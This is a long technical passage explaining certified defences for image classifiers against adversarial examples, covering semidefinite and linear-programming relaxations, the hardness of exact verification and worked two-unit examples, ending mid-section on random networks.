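# Certified defences against adversarial examples: semidefinite relaxation, differential privacy and the limits of scale

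## What does a robustness certificate promise?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can often make an accurate network fail by altering a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A certified defence provides a proof, called a certificate, that no alteration within a stated size changes the network's prediction for a particular input. Two ways of producing such proofs emerged around 2018. One uses convex optimisation, notably semidefinite programming, to bound the damage the worst possible alteration can do. The other adds random noise to the input, in amounts taken from differential privacy (a theory for protecting personal records), and certifies the prediction averaged over that noise.

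A robustness certificate covers the stability of a label, which is narrower than its correctness. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can formally define when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. But the claim that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged can be stated mathematically once "small" is defined.

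### Scores, margins and the attacker

The classifiers discussed here compute a score f_i(x) for each class i on input x and predict the class with the highest score. The margin of the correct class y over a rival class j is f_y(x) − f_j(x). The prediction is correct when this margin is positive for every rival.

A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z). A positive number passes through unchanged (the unit is active) and a negative one becomes zero (the unit is inactive). Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

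The attacker works in the "white-box" setting that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes, knowing the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, but not the outcomes of random draws made at test time. The only restriction is that the size of the change may not exceed the attack radius r. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity attacker may change every pixel by up to r. An l2 attacker may distribute the change in any way, as long as its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) is at most r. The set of inputs within reach is called a ball in both cases, although the l-infinity ball is shaped like a box.

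A radius can be interpreted only if its norm is known. A common l-infinity radius for colour photographs is 0.031, or about 8 steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. Much of the early work on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used 0.1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.1 gives a perturbation of l2 length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

### Attacks from below, certificates from above

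Researchers want to know the worst-case error, which is the share of test inputs on which the best possible attacker, within the radius, could cause a mistake. This usually can't be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack gives the lower limit, because every input it breaks is certainly breakable. The standard heuristic is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe how it repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss (a measure of how wrong it is), projecting the result back into the ball if it has left. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that attacks relying on gradients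 alone would not do much better. They also conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with far higher loss, which is why a failed attack does not prove that an input is unbreakable.

Certificates give an upper limit on the error that attacks can cause. For each rival class, a certificate relies on a proven lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. If all these bounds are positive, the input is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. Certified error is the share that fail either condition, and no attack within the radius, known or unknown, can push the error above it.

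The gap between the error an attack finds and the upper bound a certificate gives varies. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested a four-layer MNIST network at l-infinity radius 0.1. PGD broke 9% of the test images, and the semidefinite certificate failed to prove 18% robust. The true worst-case error on those images is therefore between 9% and 18%. Neither method determines whether the images that PGD failed to break and the certificate failed to prove are robust.

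The choice of bound also matters during training. Training a network against an attack minimises a lower bound on its worst-case loss. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that this tends to favour parameters where the measured loss is low, which can happen merely because the attack works badly there. Minimising an upper bound instead steers training away from parameters where the bound is loose, because a loose upper bound makes the loss look high.

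By 2018, the record of defences without proofs gave good reason to want certificates. Stronger attacks had broken defensive distillation, an early favourite, and training against one-step attacks. Athalye and his co-authors then examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what Athalye's team calls obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or numerically useless. These stalled gradient-based attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, all within the limits the defenders had set. Used on their own, the six kept at most 9% accuracy. Mądry's training against PGD did better, with 47% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image collection at radius 0.031.

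Athalye and colleagues left out the two defences with provable claims, so their study does not test certification. It does show that surviving known attacks had been weak evidence of a defence's robustness, because a robust defence has to withstand every attack, including those not yet known.

### The linear case, where the two limits meet

For a linear classifier the whole problem has an exact solution that fits in a few lines. Let the score of class i be f_i(x) = w_i · x, where w_i holds one weight per pixel and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Let v = w_y − w_j be the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of a rival. The margin is then v · x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes it to

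v · (x + δ) = v · x + v · δ.

The last term is a sum of products v_k δ_k, one per pixel. Under an l-infinity limit every δ_k lies between −r and r, so no product can be lower than −r|v_k|. Adding these up gives

v · (x + δ) ≥ v · x − r‖v‖₁,

where ‖v‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. The margin falls by at most r times the l1 norm of the weight difference.

The attacker can achieve exactly this fall by lowering every pixel with a positive v_k by r and raising every pixel with a negative one by r. The best attack and the best certificate therefore meet at the same number. The input is certifiable at radius r precisely when its margin exceeds r‖v‖₁ for every rival, and the largest certifiable radius is the smallest ratio of margin to ‖v‖₁ over all the rivals. (If pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, a pixel that is already black cannot go lower. The bound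 remains valid, but the attacker may fall somewhat short of it.)

Tiny changes can do great harm because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose that each of the 784 entries of v has size 0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the margin by only 0.001, but changing all 784 by that amount can move it by 0.784. For an l2 attacker, the Euclidean length of v replaces the l1 norm. That length is 0.28 here, so an l2 perturbation of length 0.1 can reduce the margin by at most 0.028.

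A network with ReLUs has no single v, because the slope of the margin varies within the ball. The slope at the original image can differ greatly from the slope nearby, so the first semidefinite certificate, for networks with one hidden layer, bounds the slope over the entire ball.

### Why exact verification is hard

A verification method is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. It is complete if it always either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. An incomplete method may stop without an answer. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026), for example, a positive lower bound on the margin guarantees robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive, so the input may still be robust.

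Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a complete method for ReLU networks on top of the simplex algorithm, which solves linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints). Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the remaining question is a linear program. There are up to 2^n combinations for n units, but Reluplex avoids trying most of them. On a 300-ReLU network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, some robustness queries took around a second and one took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Soundness is not fully guaranteed, because the software computes in rounded floating-point numbers and Katz and colleagues left exact rechecking to future work.

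The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable, because deciding whether some allowed input drives a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose positive answers are quick to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Katz and his co-authors first claimed the result. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and the repaired argument is short enough to sketch.

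For the "quick to check" half, the witness is a list stating which ReLUs are active. Given the list, a linear program settles the rest in polynomial time. (Katz's team had used the offending input itself as the witness, without showing that one can write it down in a reasonable number of digits.)

To prove the "hardest" half, one builds a network that encodes 3SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete. Given many clauses of the form "a or b or c", with negations allowed, the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − a negates a. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. The construction must also keep the inputs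 from taking values such as 0.4, which the original version failed to do. Sälzer and Lange add the expression max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and require it to be zero. Any fast, general verifier could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer, if that layer may be wide, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide, if they may be deep. Only a cap on the total number of ReLUs makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. These results concern the worst case, and networks trained in practice can be easier to verify, as Reluplex's quick answers suggest. Yet in 2026 Boyer and colleagues still describe complete verifiers as hard to scale to deep networks or high-dimensional data.

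### Trading exactness for speed

A convex relaxation is sound but not complete. Finding the lowest margin over all the combinations of input and unit values that a real network can produce is hard, because those combinations form a set that is not convex. The relaxation replaces this set with a larger convex one, without dents or holes, over which an optimiser can reliably find the minimum. Because the larger set contains every real combination, its minimum cannot be higher than the true one. If that minimum is positive, the input is safe. If it is negative, the input may still be safe, because the minimum may come from a combination that no actual input produces.

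Linear and semidefinite programs differ in how they enlarge the set. The linear program (LP) treats each ReLU separately. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, the true outputs lie on a bent line, and the LP allows the whole triangle between that line and the straight segment joining its ends. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the LP allows any value from 0 to ½. All units can take their worst values at once, even if no input would produce them together, and the slack accumulates over hundreds of units.

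The semidefinite program (SDP) adds variables that stand for products of pairs of values. It requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, as any matrix of actual products would. This constraint links the units, so pushing one to an extreme limits the others. On the four-layer network whose certified error was 18% with the SDP, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the LP certified none of the test images. However, the matrix grows with the square of the number of units, so the SDP's greater precision requires more memory and time.

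### Attackers outside the ball

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against reading too much into a robustness certificate. It measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but doesn't show whether the current label is right. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would receive a certificate for every picture. More troubling, an input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

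Certified accuracy addresses the problem of the constant classifier because it counts only correct predictions, but a deployed system has no correct answers to check against. A certificate may also be issued for an input that an attacker has already altered. If the certified radius around that input is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original lies inside the certified ball and must receive the same label, so the attack has not changed the prediction. A certified adversarial example is therefore possible only when the attacker's change exceeds the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for an attacker known to stay within the limit, but they object that users will hear "certified" and forget this condition.

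The main objection to the whole programme is that real attackers are not confined to norm balls. Rotating or shifting a picture is enough to take it outside the ball. Moving a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel changes the values along its edges by nearly 1, about ten times the MNIST radius of 0.1, though any reader still sees the same digit. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang addressed this objection in their November 2018 paper on deeper networks. They noted that many successful attacks use clearly visible changes or, in text, rewordings that preserve the meaning. They replied that norm-ball guarantees are "sufficient but not necessary for robustness against adversaries in the real world". They added that the l-infinity problem was still unsolved for multi-layer networks, and that they expected the mathematics to be useful later for richer models of the attacker.

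The first part of the reply is hard to accept as worded, because a guarantee at radius 0.1 is not sufficient against the shifted digit. A better argument for norm balls is that robustness to small pixel changes is necessary. An attacker who can also rotate pictures or put stickers on objects is at least as dangerous as one who can only adjust pixels slightly, so a classifier that fails against the weaker attacker is not robust against the stronger one. Raghunathan and colleagues said their SDP could be extended to any attacker whose limits take the form of linear and quadratic constraints on the input, such as an l2 ball. They acknowledged that nobody yet had a well-defined mathematical model of visible tampering or reworded sentences.

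## How does a semidefinite program bound every attack on a two-layer network?

In January 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues extended the certificate for linear classifiers to networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because such networks have two sets of weights. The gradient of the margin replaces the weight difference, and a semidefinite program gives an upper bound on the gradient's l1 norm.

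### From the attack to the gradient

Take a network with d inputs and m hidden units. Its first weight matrix W has one row per hidden unit, and its second has one row per class. The margin of the correct class over a rival is

g(x) = v · ReLU(Wx),

where ReLU acts on each entry separately and v is now the difference between the two classes' rows in the second matrix. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel.

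The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, treats the network as linear around the original image x, which predicts that g will fall by r‖∇g(x)‖₁. Defences that train against this attack often fail, because the network can keep its gradient small at the training images but bend sharply just beside them, making the real fall much larger than the predicted one.

Raghunathan's team avoided the approximation by adding up the change in the margin along the straight line from x to the attacked image x + δ:

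g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + τδ) · δ dτ.

Every point on that line lies in the ball. As in the linear case, the term inside the integral is at least −r times the l1 norm of the gradient at that point. Replacing that norm by its largest value in the ball gives

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − r · max ‖∇g(x̃)‖₁, where x̃ ranges over the whole ball.

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the argument only requires derivatives almost everywhere. For a linear classifier, the gradient is constant, so the formula reduces to the exact linear result.

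### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. Let s be the list of these derivatives, one per hidden unit. By the chain rule the gradient is As, where A is a d × m matrix whose entry for pixel k and unit i is W_ik v_i. The input affects the gradient only through s.

Working out which patterns of active and inactive units occur inside the ball would bring back the combinatorial problem that makes exact verification slow. The certificate ignores the question. It lets every s_i take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some image produces that combination. The maximum can only rise, so the bound stays valid. (Smooth sigmoid units have derivatives of at most ¼, which makes the bound four times smaller.)

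The l1 norm of a vector z is the largest value of t · z over all t with entries between −1 and 1, because the best t copies the signs of z. The steepest possible slope is therefore at most

K = max tᵀAs, with each s_i in [0, 1] and each t_k in [−1, 1].

This expression does not depend on the image x, so one value of K per pair of classes works for every test image. Swapping the two classes only flips the signs in t and leaves K unchanged, so ten digits need 45 values. An image is certified at radius r if the margin of its class over each other class exceeds rK for that pair.

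K is still hard to compute. The expression is linear in each variable separately, so the maximum occurs with every s_i at 0 or 1, which leaves 2^500 patterns for a network with 500 hidden units. The problem closely resembles MAXCUT, the task of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Labelling the groups +1 and −1 turns MAXCUT into maximising a quadratic expression over signs. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed that a semidefinite program approximates it well, and the robustness certificate uses their method.

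Wang, Prakriya and Jha later proved in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) that computing K is MAXSNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate K arbitrarily closely on every network unless P = NP.

### Lifting the problem to a matrix

The method needs all variables on the same scale, so substitute s = (1 + s′)/2, with each s′_i between −1 and 1. Let a be the vector of row sums of A. The quantity to maximise becomes

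½ (t · a + tᵀAs′).

Now stack everything into one vector y = (1, t, s′) of length D = d + m + 1. The expression equals ¼ yᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix made of these blocks:

| | 1 | t | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | aᵀ | 0 |
| **t** | a | 0 | A |
| **s′** | 0 | Aᵀ | 0 |

The linear term a belongs beside t, as the substitution requires. The January 2018 paper instead prints it in the block for s′, with column sums in place of row sums. This looks like a transcription error, since the equation just before the matrix is correct, but implementing the printed version can produce false certificates. For example, a single unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x = 0 can rise by 2r, but the printed matrix gives a bound of only r because the column sum, 1 − 1 = 0, removes the linear term. Wang and colleagues derive the same semidefinite program by a different route, and their matrix has the linear term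 beside t.

The products of pairs of entries of y form a matrix P = yyᵀ, and ¼ yᵀMy is a quarter of the sum of products of matching entries of M and P, written ¼⟨M, P⟩. That is linear in P. Any P built this way has no negative eigenvalues, has diagonal entries of at most 1, and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition is the only one that is not convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program:

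K ≤ K_SDP = ¼ max ⟨M, P⟩, over all P with no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1.

A matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between vectors. Dropping the rank condition therefore allows each variable, originally a number between −1 and 1, to be a vector of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions.

Raghunathan's team offered the relaxation without a guarantee on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues later showed that K_SDP is never more than K_G times K, where K_G is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but is below 1.783. On MNIST networks with 8 and 16 hidden units, small enough to try every pattern, they found that K_SDP was only 5 to 6% above K.

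### A network with two hidden units

The derivation can be followed by hand on the function

h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

a pair of units that Raghunathan and colleagues used as an illustration in a later paper. Suppose that h is the score of the rival class, that the correct class always scores 1, and that the image is x = (0, 0), where the margin is 1.

If both units are active, h = 2x₁, which is at most 2r. If only one is active, h is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2r. The margin therefore falls by 2r in the true worst case, so no attack succeeds below radius 0.5.

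Ignoring signs, A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The l1 norm of As is |s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|, which is twice the larger of s₁ and s₂. Its maximum is K = 2, so the quadratic problem still gives the exact answer here, even with the derivatives freed.

The loss comes from dropping the rank condition. With vectors in place of numbers, and e for the vector that replaces the constant 1, the program maximises

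½ [2 t₁ · e + t₁ · (s′₁ + s′₂) + t₂ · (s′₁ − s′₂)].

If s′₁ and s′₂ are signs, either their difference or their sum is zero. If they are instead unit vectors at right angles, their sum and difference both have length √2. When t₁ points along the sum, t₂ along the difference, and e along t₁, the total is ½(2 + √2 + √2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. No other arrangement gives a larger total, because the squared lengths of the sum and the difference add up to at most 4.

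The SDP therefore bounds the fall in the margin by 2.41r and certifies the image up to radius 0.414. A simpler bound multiplies norms. An l-infinity perturbation of size r has Euclidean length at most r√d. The first layer stretches it by at most the spectral norm of W (its largest singular value), the ReLUs never stretch it, and the last layer multiplies it by at most the length of v. Here √d, the spectral norm and the length of v all equal √2, so this spectral bound is 2√2·r, about 2.83r, and certifies the image only up to radius 0.354. Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, raises the bound to 4r.

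### The dual, and why an unfinished answer is still a proof

Solving a semidefinite program after every update of the weights would make training impractically slow. Raghunathan's team avoided this by switching to the dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Choose any vector c with D entries and split the objective:

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ c_k P_kk.

The first term is at most the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, times the sum of the diagonal of P. Since each diagonal entry is at most 1, that sum is at most D. The second term is at most the sum of the positive entries of c. Writing λ⁺ for the largest eigenvalue or zero, whichever is greater,

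⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_k, 0).

This holds for every allowed P and every c. By duality, the best c makes the two sides equal at the optimal P, but the certificate doesn't depend on finding it. If the search for c stops early, the resulting number is above the true maximum, so it is still a valid certificate, though a weaker one. Stopping a search for P early gives a number below the true maximum, which proves nothing about robustness.

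On the two-unit network, D is 5. Setting c to zero, which requires no search, gives a largest eigenvalue of √6 and a bound of (5√6/4)r, or about 3.06r. Setting c = (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2) makes the largest eigenvalue zero. The entries of c then sum to 4 + 4√2, and a quarter of that sum gives the optimal bound, (1 + √2)r.

### Training the network and its certificate together

The dual lets gradient descent optimise the certificate during training. The training objective is an ordinary classification loss, which pushes the margins up, plus a weighted sum of the dual bounds on the slope over all pairs of classes, which pushes K_SDP down. The optimiser adjusts W, the second-layer weights and the vectors c at the same time, so the certificate and the network improve together.

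The expensive step is the largest eigenvalue. If u is the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1, a small change E in the matrix changes the eigenvalue by uᵀEu, so u is all that the gradient requires. The Lanczos method finds it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, without computing the other eigenvalues. For MNIST with 500 hidden units the matrix has 784 + 500 + 1 = 1,285 rows. There are 45 of these matrices, but each update picks one class at random and handles only the 9 pairs that contain it. Lanczos sometimes failed to converge when the top two eigenvalues were close, and the software then fell back on a full decomposition. (Lanczos approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so a strict proof needs a converged value.)

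Weighting all pairs of digits equally was wasteful, because some pairs had much larger margins than others. Raghunathan's team therefore recomputed the weights every 20 passes through the data, raising them for the pairs that most often decided whether a training image could be certified. This lowered both the certified error and the error under attack. The bounds obtained directly from training were almost as good as those from solving the semidefinite programs fully, which would have taken about eight hours per network.

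### The 2018 results on MNIST

The experiment compared five networks with 500 hidden units each, at l-infinity radius 0.1. The network trained on the SDP bound misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images and had a certified error of 35%. PGD with five random restarts caused errors on about 15% of the images. The strong Carlini–Wagner attack and the weaker fast gradient sign method did not push the error above 35% either, though neither was used in training.

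No attack could cause more than 35% error on the SDP-trained network, but PGD alone exceeded that on the networks trained with a penalty on the Frobenius or spectral norm of the weights. The SDP bound was fairly tight on the Frobenius-penalised network, so it mostly showed that the network was fragile. Training against PGD gave the lowest attack error, 11%, but the SDP bound on that network was far higher. Although the SDP bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, it was too loose to certify this one, which appeared to be robust.

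The 35% figure was a first for a defence that could be trained with its own proof, but it was modest even then. Mądry and colleagues had a larger convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had no certificate, but its error was only 11% under the attacks people had tried, at three times the radius. Raghunathan's team thought the shallow architecture explained most of the difference, since the PGD-trained network of the same size did only slightly better under attack than their own. But that comparison covers only errors under attack, so it can't show how many robust images the certificate missed.

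Later work on the same weights answers that question. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes an exact solver that assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each ReLU that an attack might switch on or off. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the test set and failed to certify 30.81%. The SDP had certified 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, so the two methods together leave about 27% uncertified. (The 14.36% is slightly below the PGD result, possibly because the solver kept pixel values between 0 and 1, which the original definition of the attack did not require.) A second semidefinite program, published by Raghunathan and colleagues in November 2018, left only 20% of a sample of 1,000 images uncertified. At least 15 of the original 35 percentage points therefore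 came from looseness in the first proof, on images where no attack could succeed.

### The rival linear program

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) independently developed another trainable certificate. It uses the LP relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a triangle, and also computes its bound from the dual. A single backward pass through a slightly altered copy of the network gives the dual variables, and any allowed choice of them gives a valid bound, as with the SDP. The method uses a separate linear program for every image and rival class, whereas the SDP uses one program per pair of classes. It also handles deeper and convolutional networks. A convolutional network trained this way reached a certified error of 5.8% on MNIST at radius 0.1, compared with 35% for the SDP.

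To compare the methods on equal terms, Wong and Kolter trained a network with the same 500 hidden units, and Raghunathan's team applied both certificates to both networks:

| Network | Error under PGD | Certified error, SDP | Certified error, LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate works on the network trained for it but gives almost no useful guarantee for the other, although neither network is easy to attack. On small networks like these, the LP-trained network has the better guarantee, but Wong and Kolter note that it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Both groups suggested combining the two bounds.

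The two-unit network shows why neither bound is always tighter. At x = (0, 0), the input of each ReLU ranges from −2r to 2r. The LP's triangle relaxation allows each unit an output of up to half its input plus r, so the sum can reach 3r, which is looser than the SDP's 2.41r. At x = (1, 0) with r below 0.5, both units remain active throughout the ball, so the triangles shrink to straight lines and the LP gives the exact answer, 2r. The SDP bound is still 2.41r because it doesn't depend on the input's location.

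### Why training makes a bound tight

Minimising an upper bound steers training away from networks on which the bound is loose. The SDP and LP relaxations are loose on different networks, so they steer training towards different networks.

The LP is exact for any ReLU that can't switch between active and inactive inside the ball, so LP training favours networks whose units rarely switch. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical image, 20% of the hidden units could switch in the LP-trained network and 75% in the SDP-trained one, which accounts for the 99% in the table. Units that can switch also slow down exact methods. Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 312 seconds per image on the SDP-trained network, where about 298 of the 500 units might switch, and under 4 seconds on a PGD-trained network where 55 of 400 might.

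The SDP bound limits the slope over all combinations of active and inactive units, and hence over the entire input space, so it does not take advantage of stable units. A network that is flat around real digits but steep among meaningless pixel patterns gets a poor bound, even if no attacker could reach the steep regions from a real digit. Training on the bound removes steepness everywhere, including where it does no harm. Training against PGD uses only points near the training images, so it provides no incentive to reduce steepness elsewhere.

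Measurements by Wang's team fit this explanation. On a network with 256 hidden units, K_SDP was 425, and the steepest slope they found by sampling 200,000 inputs was 307, so the SDP bound was at most 39% above the true maximum slope. They did not test PGD-trained networks. If the same holds for those networks, most of the looseness there comes from bounding the slope everywhere when only the slope near the image matters, and solving the quadratic problem more accurately would help little.

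Training has a similar effect on certificates from linear programs (LPs). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares LP certificates with the errors that attacks and exact solvers find on MNIST networks. The certificates are very loose after ordinary or adversarial training and much closer to the true error after LP training.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared verifying networks to verifying software. Verifying an arbitrary program is impossible in general, but programmers can write programs with verification in mind, and networks can likewise be trained to be verifiable. However, a network that must keep its slope low everywhere has less freedom to fit the data. Wang and colleagues point out that a loose estimate of the slope makes this worse, because training then penalises steepness that the network does not have, which reduces accuracy.

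## How does the semidefinite bound extend to deeper networks, and how tight is it?

The January 2018 certificate, the gradient SDP, bounds the slope of a network with one hidden layer over the whole input space. In November 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues published another semidefinite program, which works directly with the activations (the outputs of the hidden units). This activation SDP applies to ReLU networks of any depth, and its bound depends on where the image lies in the input space, but it must be solved separately for every image and rival class.

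### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

A ReLU with input p has output z = max(0, p) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p and z(z − p) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = p, and the inequalities require z to be the larger of the two. A pixel x that must stay between l and u satisfies (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For an l-infinity attacker, l is the original pixel value minus r, and u is the original value plus r.

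The attacker wants to maximise the rival class's lead over the correct class, which is the negative of the margin. This lead is a linear function q · z, where z contains the hidden units' outputs. For each unit in the last hidden layer, the entry of q is the rival's output weight minus the correct class's. The entries for earlier units are zero. An image is safe from a rival if the largest possible lead is below zero.

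The lifting step is the one that turned the gradient problem into an SDP. Stack the number 1, all the pixels and all the activations into one vector y, and let P = yyᵀ. Write P[ab] for the entry that stands for the product of a and b, and P[a] for the entry that stands for a alone (its product with 1). Every condition above is linear in these entries. Dropping the requirement that P have rank one gives the program: maximise q · P[z], subject to

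- P[z_i] ≥ 0 and P[z_i] ≥ P[p_i] for every hidden unit i;
- P[z_i²] = P[z_i p_i] for every hidden unit i;
- P[x_k²] ≤ (l_k + u_k) P[x_k] − l_k u_k for every pixel k, and the same condition for every hidden unit that feeds a later hidden layer;
- P[1] = 1, and P has no negative eigenvalues.

Each p_i is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, so P[p_i] and P[z_i p_i] are weighted sums of entries of P. A network with 784 pixels and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units gives a matrix with 1,135 rows.

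### Numbers become vectors

As in the gradient SDP, the relaxation replaces every number with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a vector **e** of length 1, and the component of any other vector along **e** is the value of the number it replaces. If every vector in the solution points along **e** or directly against it, the vectors act as ordinary numbers and the bound is exact. Any slack in the bound comes from vectors that point in other directions.

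For a ReLU, the quadratic equation becomes **z** · (**z** − **p**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **p**. Since the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, **z** must lie on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **p**. The largest component along **e** that any point of this sphere has is

½(**p** · **e** + ‖**p**‖),

half the sum of the value and the length of **p**. If **p** lies along **e**, its length equals |p| and the formula gives max(0, p), the correct output. If **p** has the same value but tilts, it is longer, and the relaxation allows too large an output. Conditions that keep the vectors short therefore tighten the bound. The pixel conditions have this effect, because they confine each pixel's vector to a ball of radius ½(u − l) around the point ½(l + u)**e**.

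### Why the hidden units need limits too

In a deep network, each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so long vectors in an early layer loosen the relaxation in every later layer. The function ReLU(ReLU(x)) is a minimal example, because the outer ReLU changes nothing in the real network. Suppose x ranges from −r to r. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows the inner ReLU to output up to 0.5r and the outer one up to 0.65r. Adding the condition that the inner output lies between 0 and r lowers the outer bound to 0.60r.

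Raghunathan and colleagues obtain such limits by interval arithmetic. For the lower limit of p, multiply each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then add up. The upper limit works the other way round. Applying the ReLU to both gives limits on the activation. (The published formula leaves out this last step. Without it, a unit that is always inactive gets an interval of negative numbers, which excludes its true output of zero.)

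These limits are crude because they treat each unit separately, but the program depends on them. Without the conditions on intermediate layers, the certified error on MNIST rose above 90%.

### The two-unit network again

The function h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which the gradient SDP bounded earlier, shows what the new program gains. By the sphere formula, the relaxed value of h can reach

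**x**₁ · **e** + ½(‖**x**₁ + **x**₂‖ + ‖**x**₁ − **x**₂‖).

For the image (0, 0), both pixel vectors have length at most r. The total is largest when **x**₁ = r**e** and **x**₂ is perpendicular to it with length r. This gives r + √2·r, or about 2.41r, compared with a true maximum of 2r.

The LP's bound of 3r comes from the pixels (r, 0), where the triangle allows each ReLU an output of 1.5r. In the vector picture, a ReLU with input r can output 1.5r only if ‖**p**‖ = 2r. Either **x**₁ + **x**₂ or **x**₁ − **x**₂ can be that long, but not both, because their squared lengths add up to at most 4r². The LP has no constraint linking the units in this way.

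If the image is instead at (3r, 0), h is 6r there. Both units stay active throughout the ball, so the LP is exact. In the activation SDP, **x**₁ can be 4r**e** while **x**₂ still points sideways, which gives a value of 4r + √17·r, about 2.12r above 6r.

| Image | True increase | LP | Activation SDP | Gradient SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2r | 3r | 2.41r | 2.41r |
| (3r, 0) | 2r | 2r | 2.12r | 2.41r |

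The activation SDP improves as the image moves away from the region where units switch (its bound is 2.05r at (10r, 0)). But it never becomes exact along this line, so the LP is sometimes tighter. The LP is also at least as tight for a single ReLU on its own. Later versions of the SDP add the LP's upper line as a constraint, which removes the slack at units that are always active.

### A gap that grows with dimension

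Treating units jointly helps much more on large random networks. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs and m hidden units, where each first-layer weight is drawn at random from −1 and +1 and each output weight is 1. The image is all zeros and r = 1. They prove that the LP's bound on the output is at least md/2, while the SDP's is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with probability exp(−(d + m)).

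When all pixels are zero, each unit's input is also zero. Because that input could range from −d to d, the LP's triangle relaxation still allows the unit an output of d/2, so m units together give md/2.

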